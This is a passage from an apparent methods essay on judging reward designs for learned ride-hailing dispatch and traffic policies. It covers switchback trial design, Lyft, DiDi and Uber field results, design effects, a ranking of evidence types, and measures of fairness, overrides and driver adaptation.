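Longer blocks reduce carry-over, but they leave fewer blocks to compare. Suppose the effect of a policy lasts for two hours after the platform switches it off. An hour is clean only if the same policy also ran in the two hours before it. If the platform tosses a coin every hour to choose the policy, the chance of getting the same policy three times in a row is 1/4, so only a quarter of the hours are clean. If it tosses the coin every three hours, two thirds of the hours are clean, but two weeks contain 112 tosses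 instead of 336. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, stress that the precision of a switchback depends on the number of assignments. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) used records of earlier trials on a ride-sharing platform to choose a design. The best one had blocks of random length, on average twice as long as the platform's usual ones, and reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by 33%.

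The same design would suit the Nashville speed limits. The Tennessee Department of Transportation didn't want to switch its signs off to collect comparison data, but a trial could leave them on and alternate between two policies trained on different rewards.

### Effects on drivers and riders

Besides Lyft's trial, three others report separate figures for drivers and for completed or cancelled trips. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested a new value-learning method for two weeks in five of DiDi's international cities. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that chooses all the pairs itself, for two weeks in three DiDi cities. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a value-based method that the company has deployed in more than 400 cities.

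| Trial | Drivers | Riders and trips |
|---|---|---|
| Azagirre and colleagues (Lyft) | No figure in the table of results | Requests with no driver available −13%; cancellations −3%; five-star ratings +1% |
| Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues (DiDi) | Total income +1.34% | Completion rate +0.42% |
| Liu and colleagues (DiDi) | Income +2.99%; cancellations by drivers −6.99% | Cancellations by riders after a driver accepts −7.61%; pickup time −1.84% |
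| Uber | Earnings +0.52% | Cancellations −2.2% |

The omission in the first row is odd, because drivers' earnings are the reward that Lyft's algorithm learns from. Azagirre and colleagues do mention higher earnings opportunities for drivers and more than $30 million a year in extra revenue for Lyft. Kellogg Insight (2023), a publication of one author's business school, reports a corresponding rise in drivers' earnings but gives no separate figure.

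A rise in total income also does not show which drivers gained. An increase of 1.34% could mean that 900 of every 1,000 drivers earn 2.6% more and the other 100 earn 10% less. Lyft, Uber and the 2022 DiDi paper do not break their results down by driver.

These trials are much better evidence than either Nashville project produced, but they compare a new dispatch system with an old one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in the 2022 trial, learning supplied only the values while a conventional optimiser made the matches. The gain could come simply from looking further ahead, and another reward that looked equally far ahead might have done as well or better.

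The same trial also shows that a comparison with only the old system can miss a change in how methods rank. In one of the two cities that Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues used for both simulated and live tests, driver income rose by 4.28% in simulation and 1.98% in reality. In the other, it rose by 1.36% and 1.26%. They conclude that the simulator is fairly realistic because the simulated and live changes were in the same direction. But in the second city, two earlier learned methods had raised income more in simulation, by 1.96% and 1.53%. The live trial included neither of them, so it couldn't show whether they would also have ranked higher in reality.

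Liu and colleagues did compare how several systems ranked on replayed data and live in the same city. They tested the old system, the new one, and a hybrid that used the new system's predictions in the old pipeline. In both settings, the new system came first for answered requests, completed trips and revenue, and the hybrid came first for pickup time. The live gains were several times larger; completed trips, for instance, rose by 5.37% live and 1.17% in simulation. The simulator therefore ranked the systems correctly but, this time, greatly underestimated the gains. (The one-hour blocks were shorter than Lyft's settling time, but this system optimises the current batch of requests, so there should be less carry-over between blocks.) However, the systems differ in design, and the new one learns from records of completed trips instead of a reward.

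*An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach…* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its learned dispatch method outperformed competing methods on DiDi benchmarks for matching efficiency and user experience. This result also compares methods rather than rewards.

I see no technical obstacle to a proper comparison. A platform could use the same method to train three policies, rewarding one for fares alone, one for fares minus a penalty for long pickups, and one for fares minus a penalty for unequal incomes, then rotate them through the same cities. The trial should include more than one city, because the best balance may differ between cities. When Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tuned their matching weights in simulation, the weight on pickup distance was more than 100 times larger in one city than in another.

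### Groups, blocks and cities as units of evidence

People who play in the same group affect one another, so their results are not independent. If one player empties the common pool, all four earn little. The usual correction divides the number of people by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between the results of two people in the same group. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 · 0.5 = 2.5. The 640 people in the first common-pool experiment would then carry as much information as 256 independent ones. Standard errors grow by the square root of 2.5, about 1.6, so an effect that seemed to be 2.5 standard errors from zero is really only 1.6 away.

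For a result that belongs to the whole group, such as the surplus, ρ is 1, so there are 160 observations. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two rewards, a trial needs about 63 groups per reward. With groups of four, a trial of three rewards would need about 750 people, not many more than that experiment had.

The unit in a switchback trial is the time block, so the 2022 DiDi trial had 560 units (two weeks of three-hour blocks in five cities), although it covered about 12 million ride requests. For judging whether the method would work in a new city, the units are the cities, and there are only five. The 1.34% rise in income is an average weighted mostly towards the two largest cities, which gained 1.98% and 1.26%. One of the smaller cities lost 0.74%. Counting each city equally gives an average rise of 0.58% with a standard error of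 about 0.5, which is compatible with no effect in a typical city.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table goes roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | Gap it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Varied simulators | Dynamics, if the designers vary the right things | How real people respond |
| Virtual players | Population, within the range of recorded behaviour | Responses to anything new |
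| Laboratory groups | Population and objective | Real stakes and physical conditions |
| Open-loop test | Dynamics, through real sensors and delays | Any reaction to the policy's actions |
| Uncontrolled deployment | All three, mixed with everything else that changed | The counterfactual |
| Randomised deployment | All three, as one combined effect | Which gap was responsible; slow changes |

The order of the middle steps is debatable. An open-loop test uses data from the place where the policy will run, but it can't show how people respond, and a laboratory experiment is far better for that question. Uncontrolled deployment ranks above both only because it is the first step at which the policy acts on the people it is meant for. Without a counterfactual, its results can be hard to interpret, as were the fuel savings in the traffic behind the Nashville test cars.

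Simulation and open-loop tests are most useful for eliminating rewards. A designer can test a dozen rewards in simulators with different delays and models of human behaviour, and drop any whose rank depends on one assumption. An open-loop test can also run several policies on the same data.

Before relying on virtual players, researchers should know how much real people differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues had three groups of people play the same customers, and scored how closely each simulated customer resembled people on a scale of 0 to 100. The best scored 76.0. People compared with other people scored 92.7, so a perfect imitation should score about that, not 100.

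Taking the steps one at a time can also help explain a reversal. If two rewards swap ranks when virtual players replace scripted ones, the population gap is the likely cause. If they swap when real sensor data replace simulated data, the cause is probably the dynamics gap. If one reward keeps scoring higher but people prefer the other, the problem is what the score measures.

### Measures besides the group's score

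Besides the total, a trial should report how the worst-off tenth did under each reward and whether the same people lost out every time. An average over many groups can hide a policy that always sends the bad trips to the same drivers.

Acceptance includes what people do, such as declining trips, leaving a game or cancelling rides, as well as what they say in questionnaires. In the DiDi trial by Liu and colleagues, the share of offers that drivers accepted rose by 13.96%. The offers may have been better, but the share can also rise when the drivers who are hardest to please receive fewer offers, so a trial should also count the people who receive none.

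A trial should count overrides separately for each reward. If the guards replace 5% of one policy's choices and 30% of another's, the second result largely reflects the guards. The count should include software fallbacks. The new DiDi system returns a batch to the old one whenever its output is late or malformed, and Uber's matching system automatically relies less on the learned values when their accuracy drops. Two rewards could therefore influence decisions to different degrees without anyone planning it.

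The main outcome also has to be common enough to measure. Detecting a 10% difference in crashes between two policies would take about six years at the rate in the Nashville crash analysis, which was 42 a month. Measuring sudden braking or late warnings instead would give an answer much sooner, provided they predict crashes.

Adaptation is the hardest thing to measure, because a switchback can barely detect it. A driver who works under both policies on the same day has no reason to change neighbourhoods or working hours for one of them. Repeating a game, as in the common-pool study, can reveal learning over an hour or so. Slower changes require leaving one policy in place. DiDi did this in one city from December 2021 and used 36 others to estimate what would have happened there otherwise. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues report an improvement of about 5.3% on an undisclosed mix of measures,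 and suggest that switchbacks underestimate long-term effects, though they also mention seasonal changes.

Randomly assigning whole cities to different rewards for several months would be more convincing, but it would require many cities. Each city counts as one observation, so 20 cities split evenly between two rewards would give ten observations per reward, even if the trial included millions of rides.
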